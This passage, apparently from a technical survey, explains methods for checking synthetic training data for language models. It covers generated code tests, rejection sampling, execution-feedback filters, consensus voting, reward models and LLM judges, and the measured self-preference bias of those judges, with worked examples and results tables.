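The way test inputs are generated also affects how often correct solutions pass. On problems with known solutions, Wu and colleagues compared inputs that a model wrote directly with inputs from a program the model wrote using CYaRon, a library for generating contest tests. Correct solutions had a pass rate of 77.4% with the directly written inputs and 87.9% with the program's inputs.

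The paper reports a 7.85% error rate for the selected solutions on the 500 contest problems, which is the average share of tests that a solution fails. But 15% of these solutions failed at least one of their problem's 20 established tests. The 15% is the more useful figure for training data, since a program that fails on some inputs is a wrong answer.

In the audit of generated tasks, 94% of the wrong expected results were empty because the task called for a function but didn't specify any printed output. Presumably the solutions printed nothing and so agreed perfectly. A simple rule can detect this case, and the researchers added a filter for it.

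This checking takes a lot of computation. Checking 200,000 tasks took 1.6 million solutions, each with a long chain of reasoning, and 24 million program runs. But a model trained on 64,000 checked solutions scored 6.4 points higher on LiveCodeBench than one trained on unchecked solutions.

### Writing tests against existing solutions

In *EvolveCoder*, Ruan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) showed the model that writes the tests real attempts at each problem. A model that sees only the task has to guess which mistakes programmers will make. The researchers collected contest problems from public data sets and had GPT-4.1-mini rewrite them as harder ones, with about 20 tests each. Eight open models then wrote eight solutions each to every problem, giving 64 solutions per problem.

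A program runs all the solutions on all the tests and records which ones pass. A language model then uses these results to write new tests in two ways:

- In the adversarial method, it sees the two best solutions and three that differ as much as possible in which tests they pass. It looks for cases that the current tests miss.
- In the discriminative method, it sees five solutions that pass and fail nearly the same tests. Each new test has to separate them, so at least one must pass and at least one must fail.

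In the substring example, a program that counts overlapping occurrences and one that doesn't would both pass the tests with "hello" and "mississippi". The discriminative method would require a test that only one of them passes, such as the one with "aaaa".

Over three rounds, the average number of tests per problem grew from 10.8 to 35.0, and the share of solutions passing all the tests for their problem fell from 43.8% to 31.2%. Many of the extra failures probably come from bugs that the first tests missed. But a test with a wrong expected result also makes correct solutions fail, so a falling pass rate doesn't prove that the tests are better, as Ruan and colleagues acknowledge.

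To remove wrong tests, Ruan and colleagues drop any test that fewer than 10% of the solutions pass. With 64 solutions, a test needs at least seven passes to be kept. This rule is sensible if most solutions are based on a correct reading of the task. But if 60 of the 64 wrongly count overlapping occurrences, the correct test with "aaaa" gets only four passes and is removed. The rule is therefore least reliable when nearly every model misreads the task in the same way. Ruan and colleagues say they can't guarantee that the problems or the tests are correct.

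The best evidence for the new tests comes from using them to compute rewards in reinforcement learning. Qwen3-4B averaged 44.8 on a set of coding benchmarks before this training, 46.6 after training with the initial tests, and 49.0 after training with those from the last round. The final data set also had 15% more problems, which may account for part of the difference.

Errors in tests are more serious in reinforcement learning than in instruction tuning. In instruction tuning, a faulty test may let one wrong answer into the data or keep a correct one out. In reinforcement learning, the test stays in use and penalises every correct program the model writes for that problem. Wu and colleagues therefore reserve their more thoroughly checked data for reinforcement learning.

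### Learning which tests to trust

When a model has written several test sets for a problem, someone has to choose one. In *EVOSYN*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) had a model search for a good selection rule. They began with a simple rule that ranks programs by how many test sets they pass and test sets by how many programs pass them. This rule is flawed because a test set that every program passes gets the top rank.

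DeepSeek-V3 then rewrote the rule over 20 rounds. To score each version, the researchers used around 50 problems with human-checked tests. A rule succeeds on a problem if it meets two conditions:

- The solution it ranks highest passes the human-checked tests.
- The test set it ranks highest gives the same verdicts as the human-checked tests on the best and worst solutions.

The initial rule succeeded on 48.2% of the problems. The best one that the search found did more than 10 points better, which suggests that it still failed on around 40%. Its score for a test set t is based on Q, the share of all test sets that a solution passes:

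$$D(t) = \text{average } Q \text{ of solutions that pass } t \;-\; \text{average } Q \text{ of solutions that fail } t$$

A test set scores well if good solutions pass it and poor ones fail it. A solution is "good" if it passes many of the other test sets, so the rule still relies on what most test sets have in common. In an invented example using the substring task, each test set contains one test. One solution is correct, two count overlapping occurrences, and a fourth returns 1 whenever the substring is present.

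| Test | Solutions that pass | Score |
|---|---|---|
| "mississippi", "iss" gives 2 | The correct one and both overlapping ones | 0.67 |
| "abababa", "aba" gives 3 (wrong) | Both overlapping ones | 0.33 |
| "aaaa", "aa" gives 2 | The correct one | 0.22 |

The rule correctly ranks "mississippi" first, since that test exposes the crudest solution. But two of the four solutions share the overlapping bug, so the rule ranks the incorrect test above the only test that catches it.

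For new problems, the procedure generates 16 solutions and 16 test sets and runs every solution against every test set, which takes 256 runs per problem. It discards problems where the results give no basis for ranking the test sets. Du and colleagues lost 25 problems at this stage, nearly all of them too easy, and ended up with only 231 problems for reinforcement learning.

They then trained three models on these problems, once with the test sets that the rule ranked highest and once with randomly chosen ones. The table shows the models' accuracy on LiveCodeBench.

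| Model | Before training | Random test sets | Highest-ranked test sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 17.0 | 19.9 | 22.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 16.5 | 21.1 | 24.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6 | 11.1 | 15.7 |

Both cases used the same problems, so the gap of 2 to 5 points comes from the choice of tests, apart from chance variation between training runs. The human-checked problems probably made this possible. Without them, the search could have scored a rule only by its agreement with the model's own solutions and tests, which would have rewarded rules that preserve mistakes the solutions and tests share.

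## Sampling several answers and keeping one that passes

A test can reject a wrong answer, but it can't supply a right one. The simplest way to get one is to ask the model again, so most procedures that run generated code also draw several answers per task:

```
for each task:
    draw k answers, at a temperature above 0
    run the check on every answer
    if at least one passes:
        store one of the passing answers
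    else:
        drop the task
```

For SelfCodeAlign, Wei and colleagues used a temperature of 0.7.

### How much repeated attempts help

If each answer to a task passes with probability p, all k answers fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. The chance of getting at least one that passes is therefore

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

If each attempt independently passes with probability p = 0.24, the chance that at least one passes is 24% with one attempt, 75% with five and 94% with ten. Getting one that passes takes 1/p attempts on average, or about four for p = 0.24 and 100 for p = 0.01.

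In the SelfCodeAlign experiment, about 24% of randomly chosen answers passed, but only 56% of the tasks had at least one passing answer. Wei and colleagues don't give the number of answers per task. If it was ten, as in the earlier version of their method, the formula gives 94%, which is far too high.

The formula is correct for a single task, but p varies a great deal between tasks. For example, if 44% of the tasks have p = 0 and the rest have p = 0.43, the average is still 0.24, but ten attempts produce a passing answer for only 56% of tasks. Any variation in p has this effect when k is above 1:

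$$\mathbb{E}\left[1-(1-p)^k\right] \le 1-(1-\mathbb{E}[p])^k$$

Here 𝔼 is the average over tasks, and the two sides are equal only if every task has the same p. The SelfCodeAlign figures alone don't prove that p varied, because three attempts per task would also give 56% if all the tasks were equally hard.

*Beyond Rejection Sampling* (2026) gives more direct evidence from mathematics. In it, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter model, repeatedly attempted a collection of problems called DeepMath. The model almost always solved about 40% of the problems and almost always failed on about 18%. On some of the problems it usually failed, it gave nearly the same wrong answer each time. More attempts help little on those problems, because the model is probably misreading them in the same way each time.

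### Which tasks survive

Easy tasks are more likely to get a passing answer, so dropping tasks without one makes the data easier. Suppose there are 100 easy tasks with p = 0.8, 100 medium ones with p = 0.2 and 100 hard ones with p = 0.02, and the check is always correct. The table shows how many tasks of each kind remain on average.

| Attempts per task | Easy | Medium | Hard | Hard tasks as a share of the data |
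|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 20 | 2 | 2% |
| 5 | 100 | 67 | 10 | 5% |
| 10 | 100 | 89 | 18 | 9% |
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 87 | 30% |

This assumes one stored answer per task. Storing every passing answer gives easy tasks even more weight. With ten attempts, there would be 800 answers to easy tasks, 200 to medium ones and 20 to hard ones, so the hard share would fall back to 2%.

Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *DART-Math*, found a strong bias of this kind in MetaMathQA, a data set that GPT-3.5 generated. Part of it consists of new answers to the training problems of MATH, a collection of competition problems with five difficulty levels. The hardest level had the most problems in the original collection, but 51.1% of them got no new answer. Answers to problems at this level made up only 10.5% of the new data.

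Selection can also favour certain kinds of task. BigCode trained StarCoder2-Instruct mainly on Python tasks that a program could check by running the answer. In the documentation, BigCode warns that the model may not strictly follow instructions about output format and may do worse in other programming languages.

Choosing which answer to store is separate from choosing which tasks to drop. Storing a passing answer improves the data without changing the mix of tasks. Dropping tasks that have no passing answer removes impossible ones, but also hard ones and those where a faulty test rejected every correct program. A developer could instead give the unsolved tasks to a stronger model or try to repair them.

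Wei and colleagues' main experiment doesn't separate these choices. They compared 15,600 tasks with passing answers to 15,600 tasks with randomly chosen answers, of which 24.2% passed. If both sets had used the same tasks, about 43% of the random answers would have passed (24.1% × 27,700 / 15,600). The two sets must therefore contain different tasks, so any difference between the trained models could come from the tasks as well as the answers.

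### More attempts, more wrong answers

When the check is imperfect, each extra attempt also gives a wrong answer another chance to pass. In an example with the same 300 tasks, p is now the chance that an answer is correct, and the check passes 90% of correct answers and 5% of wrong ones.

| Attempts per task | Tasks kept | Stored answers that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 102 | 90% |
| 10 | 242 | 77% |
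| 100 | 300 | 69% |

For any one task, the number of attempts doesn't affect the chance that a stored answer is correct. But extra attempts mostly add hard tasks, where 73% of the passing answers are wrong, so the data set becomes less accurate as it grows.

Impossible tasks are worse, since every answer that passes is wrong. If each answer has a 5% chance of passing, ten attempts will produce an accepted answer for about 40% of the impossible tasks. Getting at least one passing answer is therefore weak evidence that a task is possible.

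A faulty check can select a wrong answer even when most answers are right. In the earlier task of counting non-overlapping substrings, a faulty test expects 3 for "aba" in "abababa". Suppose the model writes a correct program 80% of the time and otherwise counts overlapping occurrences. A randomly chosen program would be wrong 20% of the time. But only wrong programs can pass the faulty test, so with ten attempts there is an 89% chance that at least one is wrong and ends up in the data.

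### Giving hard tasks more attempts

KodCode uses repeated attempts to keep hard questions in the data. Xu and colleagues report that the average share of questions with a successful attempt rose by over 20 percentage points as attempts increased from one to five, and by another 4 points from five to ten. The gains were larger for difficult sources such as Codeforces than for simple function requests.

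The small gain from the last five attempts is more evidence that p varies between questions. Averaged over KodCode's 12 sources, about 69% of questions had at least one success in ten attempts, and the last five attempts contributed 4 points of that. If all the questions had been equally hard, p would have been about 0.11, and the last five attempts would have contributed about 25 points.

Xu and colleagues also use the success rate to label difficulty. A question is easy if more than two-thirds of the attempts succeed, medium if between one-third and two-thirds do, and hard if fewer do. This requires no extra computation, but the label measures how often GPT-4o's solutions passed its own tests. A vague question can therefore be labeled hard because the solutions and the tests are based on different readings of it.

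DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, answered each question three times to produce the final training answers, and its programs were run against the stored tests. A mistake in those tests can therefore affect which answers are chosen at this stage too.

Tong and colleagues set a target for the number of correct answers instead of the number of attempts. They used DeepSeekMath-7B-RL, a small open model trained for mathematics, in two ways:

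- The first version keeps sampling until every problem has 40 correct answers.
- The second version gives the hardest problems up to 192 correct answers and easier ones fewer, in proportion to how often the model fails, with at least one for every problem.

Both versions stop after a maximum number of attempts, so some problems never reach the target. Without that limit, 40 correct answers would take an average of 80 attempts for p = 0.5 and 4,000 for p = 0.01. Tong and colleagues report generating 35,000 answers per hour on one A100 graphics processor. At that speed, 4,000 attempts would take about seven minutes, which is practical for a few thousand problems but not for millions.

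The approach is promising because small models can occasionally solve many problems that they can't solve reliably. DeepSeekMath-7B-RL found a correct final answer to 90% of 500 MATH problems when given more than 100 attempts at each. But the check compares only the final answer, and Tong and colleagues acknowledge that the reasoning behind a correct answer may be wrong. If a model has a 1% chance of guessing the answer on each attempt, it has a 63% chance of guessing it at least once in 100 attempts.

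Working in stages takes fewer attempts. *Dual-Phase LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives the example of two attempts at every problem, then ten at each one still unsolved, then 100 at each one that remains. With a perfect check, this would take about 10,800 attempts for the 300 tasks above. Making all 112 attempts at every task would take 33,600 and solve the same number of tasks on average.

More varied attempts can also help. *From Noise to Diversity* (2026) used 32,737 test problems that Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct had solved at most once in four attempts. Eight ordinary attempts gave a correct answer to 23.75% of them. Injecting random embeddings (lists of numbers like those that represent tokens inside the model) raised this to 49.68%, also in eight attempts.

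### From known answers to generated tests

This use of rejection sampling developed largely in work on reasoning, especially mathematics. STaR (2022), rejection-sampling fine-tuning (2023) and ReST-EM (2023) all have a model write out solutions and use the ones that reach the known final answer as training data. STaR and ReST-EM then repeat the cycle with the improved model.

These methods start with problems whose answers are already known, so they have a good way to check sampled answers. Self-Instruct and Evol-Instruct create new tasks without known answers, so a model has to generate the check too, and the check may contain the same mistakes as the answer.

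Repeating the cycle can reinforce those mistakes. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) warns that repeatedly training a model on only the highest-scoring answers can bias it towards whatever the scorer rates highly. If programs that count overlapping substrings pass the tests, for example, the next model will probably write more of them. The paper adds that the model doesn't learn what went wrong in the rejected answers.

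*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a common form of rejection sampling in which a reward model ranks the answers and developers fine-tune on the best ones. But it notes that the choice of prompts and reward model and the order of the steps "are not well documented in the literature", so it is hard to say in detail how AI companies apply the method.

### Returning the error to the model

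Instead of starting again after a failure, a program can show the model its failed answer and the error message. Meta used this approach when generating programming data for Llama 3 in 2024. If the first answer passes with probability p and each revision succeeds with probability q, the chance of success within three revisions is

$$1-(1-p)(1-q)^3$$

For p = 0.24, this is 84% if q = 0.4 and 45% if q = 0.1. At least one of four fresh attempts would succeed 67% of the time, so revision is better only if the error message makes success more likely than starting again. That seems likely for a misspelled variable name, but less so when the model has misunderstood the task.

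Unlike fresh attempts, revision can also turn a correct program into a wrong one. If a correct substring program fails because the test wrongly expects 3, the error message may lead the model to break it. If the program and the tests share a mistake, there is no error message to prompt a revision.

*CodeEvo* (Sun, Gong et al., 2025) adds an LLM judge to try to reduce both problems. One model, the Coder, writes a program with tests and runs them. Another, the Reviewer, reads the task, the program, its output and any errors. It then judges whether the program succeeded or failed and suggests improvements, but doesn't write the code itself.

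The procedure starts with one of about 5,000 existing problems and its keywords, such as "array" or "recursion", and repeats these steps for up to four rounds:

1. The Coder solves the task and the Reviewer judges the result.
2. If the verdict is failure, the Coder revises its work, up to three times.
3. If the answer passes, the program stores the pair. The Reviewer then plans and writes a harder task for the next round.
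4. If the answer still fails, the Reviewer writes a simpler task. The Coder gets one attempt at it, and the series ends.

The simpler task may preserve some material that would otherwise be lost, but it doesn't replace the hard one. The Coder can also change its tests while revising. This helps when a test is wrong, but it can let a wrong program pass, so the method relies heavily on the Reviewer to catch bad changes to the tests.

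For comparison, Sun and colleagues generated Evol-Instruct data from the same starting problems with the same models, but without this checking. They then fine-tuned two small models on each data set. The table shows pass@1 on HumanEval+ and on LiveCodeBench, which has harder, contest-style problems. In the runs labeled "32B models", a Qwen2.5-Coder model was the Coder and a general Qwen2.5 model was the Reviewer. In the other runs, gpt-oss-120B filled both roles.

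| Training data | Generated by | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B: HumanEval+ | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B: LiveCodeBench | Qwen3-8B: HumanEval+ | Qwen3-8B: LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | – | 79.9 | 17.1 | 77.4 | 39.1 |
| Evol-Instruct, 25,000 pairs | 32B models | 78.0 | 14.5 | 74.6 | 36.1 |
| CodeEvo, 17,000 pairs | 32B models | 79.9 | 22.3 | 76.4 | 39.8 |
| Evol-Instruct, 25,000 pairs | gpt-oss-120B | 80.5 | 22.5 | 78.2 | 40.9 |
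| CodeEvo, 17,000 pairs | gpt-oss-120B | 80.9 | 24.3 | 79.8 | 42.7 |
| CodeEvo, 100,000 pairs | gpt-oss-120B | 81.1 | 28.1 | 81.7 | 46.9 |

With the 32B models, Evol-Instruct data made both trained models worse, while CodeEvo data improved their LiveCodeBench scores. With gpt-oss-120B, the advantage of the 17,000 CodeEvo pairs over Evol-Instruct shrank to 1.8 points on LiveCodeBench for both models, possibly because a stronger generator makes fewer mistakes for the checks to catch. Each score comes from a single training run, so the smaller gaps could be due to chance.

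CodeEvo also writes its tasks differently, and the 17,000 pairs come from tasks that had been through at least three rounds of rewriting. Sun and colleagues didn't test the checking separately from the new way of writing tasks, so their results don't show that revision alone caused the gains. The 2026 conference version of *CodeEvo* reports the same main scores and still includes the prompt that asks the Coder to improve a failed program, but its algorithm leaves out the three revisions.

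Few of the generated pairs passed both the tests and the Reviewer, and the share fell with each round. Sun and colleagues consider this desirable because the tasks were getting harder, but some were probably also getting less clear. One of the paper's example tasks asks for an array of integers in "a circular format", with the last element pointing back to the first. Integers in an array don't point to anything, so the model can't work out what the program should return by trying again or reading an error message.

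## Checking answers that cannot be run as programs

Most tasks in a general data set such as Alpaca ask for prose, an explanation or the answer to a sum, and a sandbox can't run any of these. A program can still test individual properties of an answer, such as its length, and developers can compare several answers to the same question. For everything else, they mostly rely on another model to grade the answers.

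### Programs that test one requirement

A program can count the words in a story even though it can't judge whether the story is good. Dong, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Play with Execution Feedback*, use this kind of check in a method called AutoIF. They wrote 36 requirements by hand, such as answering without the letter E, and had a language model write more, as in Self-Instruct. In the prompt, they asked for requirements about format that a Python function can easily check.

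For each requirement, the model writes several checking functions and some test cases. Each test case is a sample answer paired with the verdict a function should give. AutoIF keeps a function only if it runs and gives the right verdict on more than half of the test cases. It also drops any test case that half or more of the functions get wrong.

One requirement in the paper is to keep the answer under 20 characters. Suppose the model writes five functions to check this. Three are correct, one also accepts answers of exactly 20 characters, and one counts words instead of characters. The table shows their results on three invented test cases.

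| Function accepts the answer if | "Yes." (4 characters) | "Yes, I know the OET." (20) | "Yes, I'm familiar with OET." (27) | Right verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `len(response) < 20` (three functions) | Accept | Reject | Reject | 3 of 3 |
| `len(response) <= 20` | Accept | Accept | Reject | 2 of 3 |
| `len(response.split()) < 20` | Accept | Accept | Accept | 1 of 3 |

The function that counts words is discarded. The one that accepts 20 characters is also wrong, but it is kept because two of its three verdicts are right.

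In the next step, back-translation, the model turns each function back into an instruction, and a small classifier compares the result with the original instruction. AutoIF drops the requirement only if the two contradict each other, which happens about 15% of the time. The faulty function would become something like "use at most 20 characters". Any answer under 20 characters also meets that requirement, so the two don't contradict each other and AutoIF should keep the function.

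To make training pairs, AutoIF attaches each requirement to 16 questions from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations that ChatGPT users shared. The model writes eight answers to each, and AutoIF keeps the answers that pass more than half of the functions. A 20-character answer would pass only the faulty one of the four remaining functions, so AutoIF would reject it. It would keep the answer if most of the functions had the same bug.

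These functions don't test whether an answer is true. If a question asks for the capital of Australia in under 20 characters, the wrong answer "Sydney" passes. In a last step, the model scores how well each answer addresses the question, and AutoIF drops answers that score below 8 out of 10. But the scoring criteria are helpfulness and relevance to the question, so an answer may not lose many points for a wrong fact.

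Dong and colleagues added this step because a requirement can conflict with the question, as when a user wants a news article but the limit is two words. Some conflicts still get through, such as one of their training examples that combines a question about managing several subcontractors with the instruction "Use only words that are the name of a body part."

The AutoIF paper reports results on IFEval, a benchmark of about 500 prompts with requirements that code can check. Under the more lenient of IFEval's two scoring rules, Qwen2-7B met all the requirements in 43.6% of prompts before training on AutoIF data. Instruction tuning on this data raised the score to 44.5% when Qwen2-72B generated the data and 52.9% when GPT-4 did. A training method that also uses failed answers, as examples of what to avoid, raised these scores to 46.6% and 59.5%, respectively.

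Leaving out all the quality checks lowered the score from 46.6% to 44.4%, so the checks account for most of that 3-point gain. The same model also improved from 52.3 to 56.6 on FollowBench, where an LLM judge grades more open-ended requirements. Training on requirements that code can check therefore seems to help with some requirements that code can't check.

AutoIF's main drawback is that it discards most of its samples. Only 26% to 34% of them passed the last step, depending on the model that generated them.

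### Prose answers about code

Some programming tasks, such as explaining a function or predicting its output, also have answers that don't run. In *VERSE*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2025) have a model write a script to check each of these answers. In one example, the task is to give the output of some JavaScript that reverses the word "Stack". A script can check the answer, "kcatS", by testing whether it is "Stack" spelled backwards.

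Explanations are harder to check. To check an explanation of a function that calculates a median, the model writes a second function that matches the explanation and compares the two functions on sample lists. This would catch an explanation that says the function returns the mean. It would probably miss one that names the right result but describes the method wrongly, because the second function would still return the median. The prompt in this example also includes the original code, so the model could copy that code's behaviour even if the explanation is vague.

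VERSE generates 20 answers and 20 checks for each instruction, which makes 400 combinations to run. The score for an answer combines its agreement with the other answers and its results on the checks:

$$R = P_{\text{same}} \times P_{\text{pass}}^{\,w}$$

P_same is the share of answers that behave the same way under the checks, and P_pass is the share of checks that the answer passes. Suppose 12 of the 20 answers are "kcatS" and pass 90% of the checks, while the other eight are "tackS" and pass 10%. With w = 1, the scores are 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54 and 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04. The weight w gets smaller when few answers pass or when the model's checks vary a lot, which makes the score depend more on P_same. A wrong answer can still score well if most of the answers and checks share its mistake.

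The highest-scoring answer to each instruction becomes training data, and the instruction is discarded if that answer scores 0. About half of the 100,000 instructions remained. Jiang and colleagues trained two code models on 40,000 of the remaining pairs and compared them with models trained on the same amount of unchecked Self-Instruct data. The average in the table covers five kinds of programming task.

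| Model | Training data | Clone detection | Code explanation | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7B | None | 12.8 | 12.6 | 21.3 |
| CodeLlama-7B | Self-Instruct | 13.4 | 30.7 | 26.2 |
| CodeLlama-7B | VERSE | 39.2 | 31.8 | 33.5 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | None | 51.8 | 34.2 | 42.6 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | Self-Instruct | 12.3 | 35.9 | 34.0 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | VERSE | 53.1 | 37.6 | 45.5 |

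DeepSeek-Coder got much worse with the unchecked data and slightly better with the checked data. But for both models, about 70% of VERSE's advantage over Self-Instruct comes from clone detection, where the model decides whether two pieces of code do the same thing. On code explanation, the advantage is only 1.1 points for one model and 1.7 for the other. The checks may work less well for explanations because the model has to rebuild a program from a description before it can test anything.

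### Comparing answers to the same question

A mathematical answer often ends in a single number or choice, which makes answers easy to compare. In majority voting, a model answers the question several times and the most common final answer is stored. Yu and colleagues drop the question if that answer gets less than half the votes.

CoT-Self-Instruct uses a stricter filter called Answer-Consistency. The model answers the finished question several more times, and the filter keeps the question-answer pair only if the majority answer matches the one the model worked out while writing the question.

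The averages below are for the same four mathematics and science benchmarks as in the earlier CoT-Self-Instruct results.

| Filter | Questions kept | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5,000 | 53.0 |
| Majority voting | 4,034 | 55.1 |
| Answer-Consistency | 2,926 | 57.2 |

The filtered sets did better even though they were smaller. The filter also helped when the sets were the same size. When Yu and colleagues trained on 893 questions, Answer-Consistency raised the average from 50.9 to 54.2.

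Only 646 of 5,000 ordinary Self-Instruct questions, written without reasoning, passed Answer-Consistency. Most of the rejected questions probably had wrong stored answers, though some may have been too hard for the model to answer consistently.

Both filters require several extra answers per question, and both fail when the model keeps making the same mistake. Suppose a weak model is asked for the average speed of a car that drives to a town at 30 km/h and returns at 60 km/h. The answer is 40 km/h, because the slow leg takes twice as long, but 45 is a tempting mistake. If the model answers 45 in 70% of its attempts and 40 in the rest, the majority of 15 fresh answers will be 45 about 95% of the time.

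If the stored answers to 100 questions like this one have the same error rate, the stored answer and the majority are both wrong in about 66.5 cases and both right in 1.5. Answer-Consistency keeps these 68 pairs, of which 2% are correct, compared with 30% before filtering. If the model were right 70% of the time instead, 98% of the kept pairs would be correct, because voting reinforces whichever answer the model already prefers.

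Agreement doesn't show that a question makes sense either. One Evol-Instruct example is a question about how many times faster light is than sound in a vacuum, where sound can't travel. A model that uses the speed of sound in air will get about 874,000 every time, so the question could easily pass both filters.

*SynCo* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) builds a similar check into reinforcement learning. One model, the Synthesizer, writes mathematics problems with solutions, and another, the Reasoner, practises on them. An optional consensus check has a model solve each problem independently and rejects the problem if the new answers don't support the Synthesizer's. The Synthesizer gets a reward of −0.5 for each rejected problem, so it should learn to write fewer of them. But it gets no penalty for a wrong answer that the other solutions share.

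For accepted problems, part of the reward depends on μ, the share of the Reasoner's attempts that reach the stored answer:

$$T(\mu) = \begin{cases} 2\mu & \text{if } \mu \le 0.5 \\ 2(1-\mu) & \text{if } \mu > 0.5 \end{cases}$$

T is highest, at 1, when half of the attempts succeed, which favours problems that are difficult but solvable. It may also favour ambiguous problems. If a problem has two readings and the Reasoner picks each one half the time, T is also 1.

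SynCo raised Qwen3-8B's average score on eight mathematics benchmarks from 72.4 to 78.7. With a Synthesizer that didn't learn during training, the average was 75.9. These figures are for the whole system, so they don't show how much the consensus check contributed.

### Scoring the answers with a reward model

Voting doesn't work for essays or advice, because two good answers rarely match. For open-ended instructions, Yu and colleagues use a method called Rejecting Instruction Preferences (RIP). A model writes several answers to each instruction, a reward model scores them, and the instruction gets the lowest of these scores.

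An instruction whose answers score 9, 9 and 2 therefore gets a 2, while one with three answers that score 6 gets a 6. The idea is presumably that a clear instruction should rarely lead to a very bad answer. But a clear instruction can also get a low score because it is hard, so RIP may remove some useful tasks.

The original version of RIP uses one cutoff for all instructions. Yu and colleagues found that this changed the mix of topics, because scores differ from one topic to another. They instead generate 32 instructions from each pair of seeds and keep the one with the highest score. This takes a lot of computation. With eight answers per instruction, for example, choosing one instruction requires 256 answers.

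RIP raised the CoT-Self-Instruct average on two benchmarks for general requests only slightly, from 53.9 to 54.7. All of the gain came from AlpacaEval, and scores on the other benchmark, Arena-Hard, fell slightly. RIP helped more with instructions from real users, raising the average from 46.8 to 50.7, probably because those instructions were noisier to begin with. On the mathematics and science questions, RIP gave an average of 56.2, between the averages for majority voting and Answer-Consistency.

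RIP can also miss a fault that affects every answer. For the Alpaca task with the missing animal-rescue article, the model might make up a fluent tweet every time, and a reward model may give them all high scores.

### Asking a model whether the answer is right

Developers can ask an LLM judge a specific question about an answer, such as whether it contains a factual error. They began using language models to grade instruction data soon after Alpaca was released. AlpaGasus, an early example, was an attempt to train a better Alpaca on less data.

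Lee and Liang (2026), in *Self-Verified Distillation*, tested how far a model can improve by judging its own answers. They took mathematics, science and programming questions from an existing data set and discarded the answers. Qwen3-4B then wrote eight new answers to each question and put every one through three checks:

1. **Does it answer the question?** The model sees only the answer and guesses the question, then compares its guess with the real one.
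2. **Is it free of errors?** The model looks for wrong facts, calculations and logic. The prompt tells it to lean towards accepting when unsure.
3. **Is it correct and complete?** The model works out its own solution and compares the two. It should accept only answers that are at least 95% correct.

Each check runs five times, and a single "no" is enough to reject the answer. The model is then fine-tuned on the answers that pass.

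The first check, guessing the question from the answer, is good at catching answers to a different question. One Alpaca task asks for the greatest common factor of 2, 4 and 2008, but the stored answer is about 2, 4 and 8, so the guessed question would have the wrong numbers. This check would not help with the Alpaca answer that gives a mean of 6.4 instead of 6.8, because that answer is about the right numbers. The other two checks would have to find that mistake.

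Requiring 15 "yes" verdicts is a weaker test than it would be if the verdicts were independent, because the same model gives all of them. With independent verdicts, if the model accepted a wrong answer 70% of the time, only about 0.5% of wrong answers would pass all 15. But if the model consistently miscalculates the car's average speed as 45 km/h, it may answer "yes" nearly every time.

The first check takes two calls, so checking each answer takes up to 20 calls to the model. A question with eight answers needs up to 168 calls, including the eight that write the answers. For the 53,125 mathematics questions, the total could reach 8.9 million.

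Lee and Liang compared the full procedure with a simpler one that only checks whether the answer is correct. The scores are the percentages of problems solved in two mathematics competitions.

| Training data for Qwen3-4B | Judge calls per answer | AIME 2026 | HMMT 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | – | 59.3 | 39.3 |
| Unchecked answers | 0 | 62.3 | 41.0 |
| Answers that pass the simple check | 5 | 64.7 | 43.7 |
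| Answers that pass all three checks | 20 | 69.3 | 46.0 |

Training on all three checks raised the scores by an average of 8.4 points, even though the model had no outside source of correct answers. Training on unchecked answers improved the model's mathematics but made it worse at programming. The comparison between the two procedures is less clear, because the full one also uses four times as many judge calls.

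The gain on AIME may be partly luck. With eight answers per question, the score was 61.0 whether each check ran once or three times, and 69.3 when it ran five times. Strict checking needs plenty of answers to choose from. With one answer per question and five runs of each check, the AIME score was 60.3, lower than with no checking.

### Do judges favour their own answers?

When the same model writes and judges answers, it may rate its own too highly. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models answer 620 medical questions. Each model then ranked all eight answers without being told which model wrote each one. On average, a judge ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other judges ranked it. All eight models showed this bias, from 0.32 places for Qwen3.8-27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

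The judges all rank the same answers, so a model doesn't look biased just because it writes better ones. Showing the judges the models' names reduced the bias slightly, by 0.09 places. The judges were probably responding to a familiar style or way of reasoning rather than deliberately favoring their own model.

Filters usually depend on a score or a yes-or-no verdict, and the scores were less consistently biased. On a scale from 0 to 5, Gemini 3.7 Flash scored its own answers 0.67 points higher than the other judges did, while GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own 0.75 points lower. The average bias across all eight models was 0.17 points. The number of wrong answers that get past a filter may therefore depend a lot on which model judges them.

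This experiment doesn't measure that number directly. Physicians had not finished reviewing the answers, so the results show only how the models differ from one another. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark for judges, uses human labels as the reference. It also finds that most judges paired with a related model favour that model's answers.

More capable models aren't necessarily fairer judges. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared 20 models on pairs of answers that two other models had scored as almost equally good. The more capable models were often just as biased towards their own answers as less capable ones, and some were more biased. Having the judge compare one aspect of quality at a time reduced the bias by 31.5% on average.

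Ansari and colleagues recommend using judges from several model families. A judge closely related to the model that wrote the answers may not be enough, because judges in their experiment also favoured answers from their own family, by an average of 1.27 places. That figure includes each model's preference for its own answers, so the bias towards other models in the family could be smaller.

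## Repairing the task instead of discarding it

Filtering wastes a lot of material. AutoIF, for example, discards roughly 70% of samples at its last step. Some rejected pairs need only a different instruction. The buggy `common` function, for instance, is correct if the task accepts any order.

Post-hoc instruction repair means changing an instruction to match an existing answer. CodeEvo's revisions instead keep the task and change the answer. Developers of AI agents also repair other parts of a task, such as its files or tests, and some base tasks on the state of a running computer so that fewer need repair.

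### Writing the instruction after the answer

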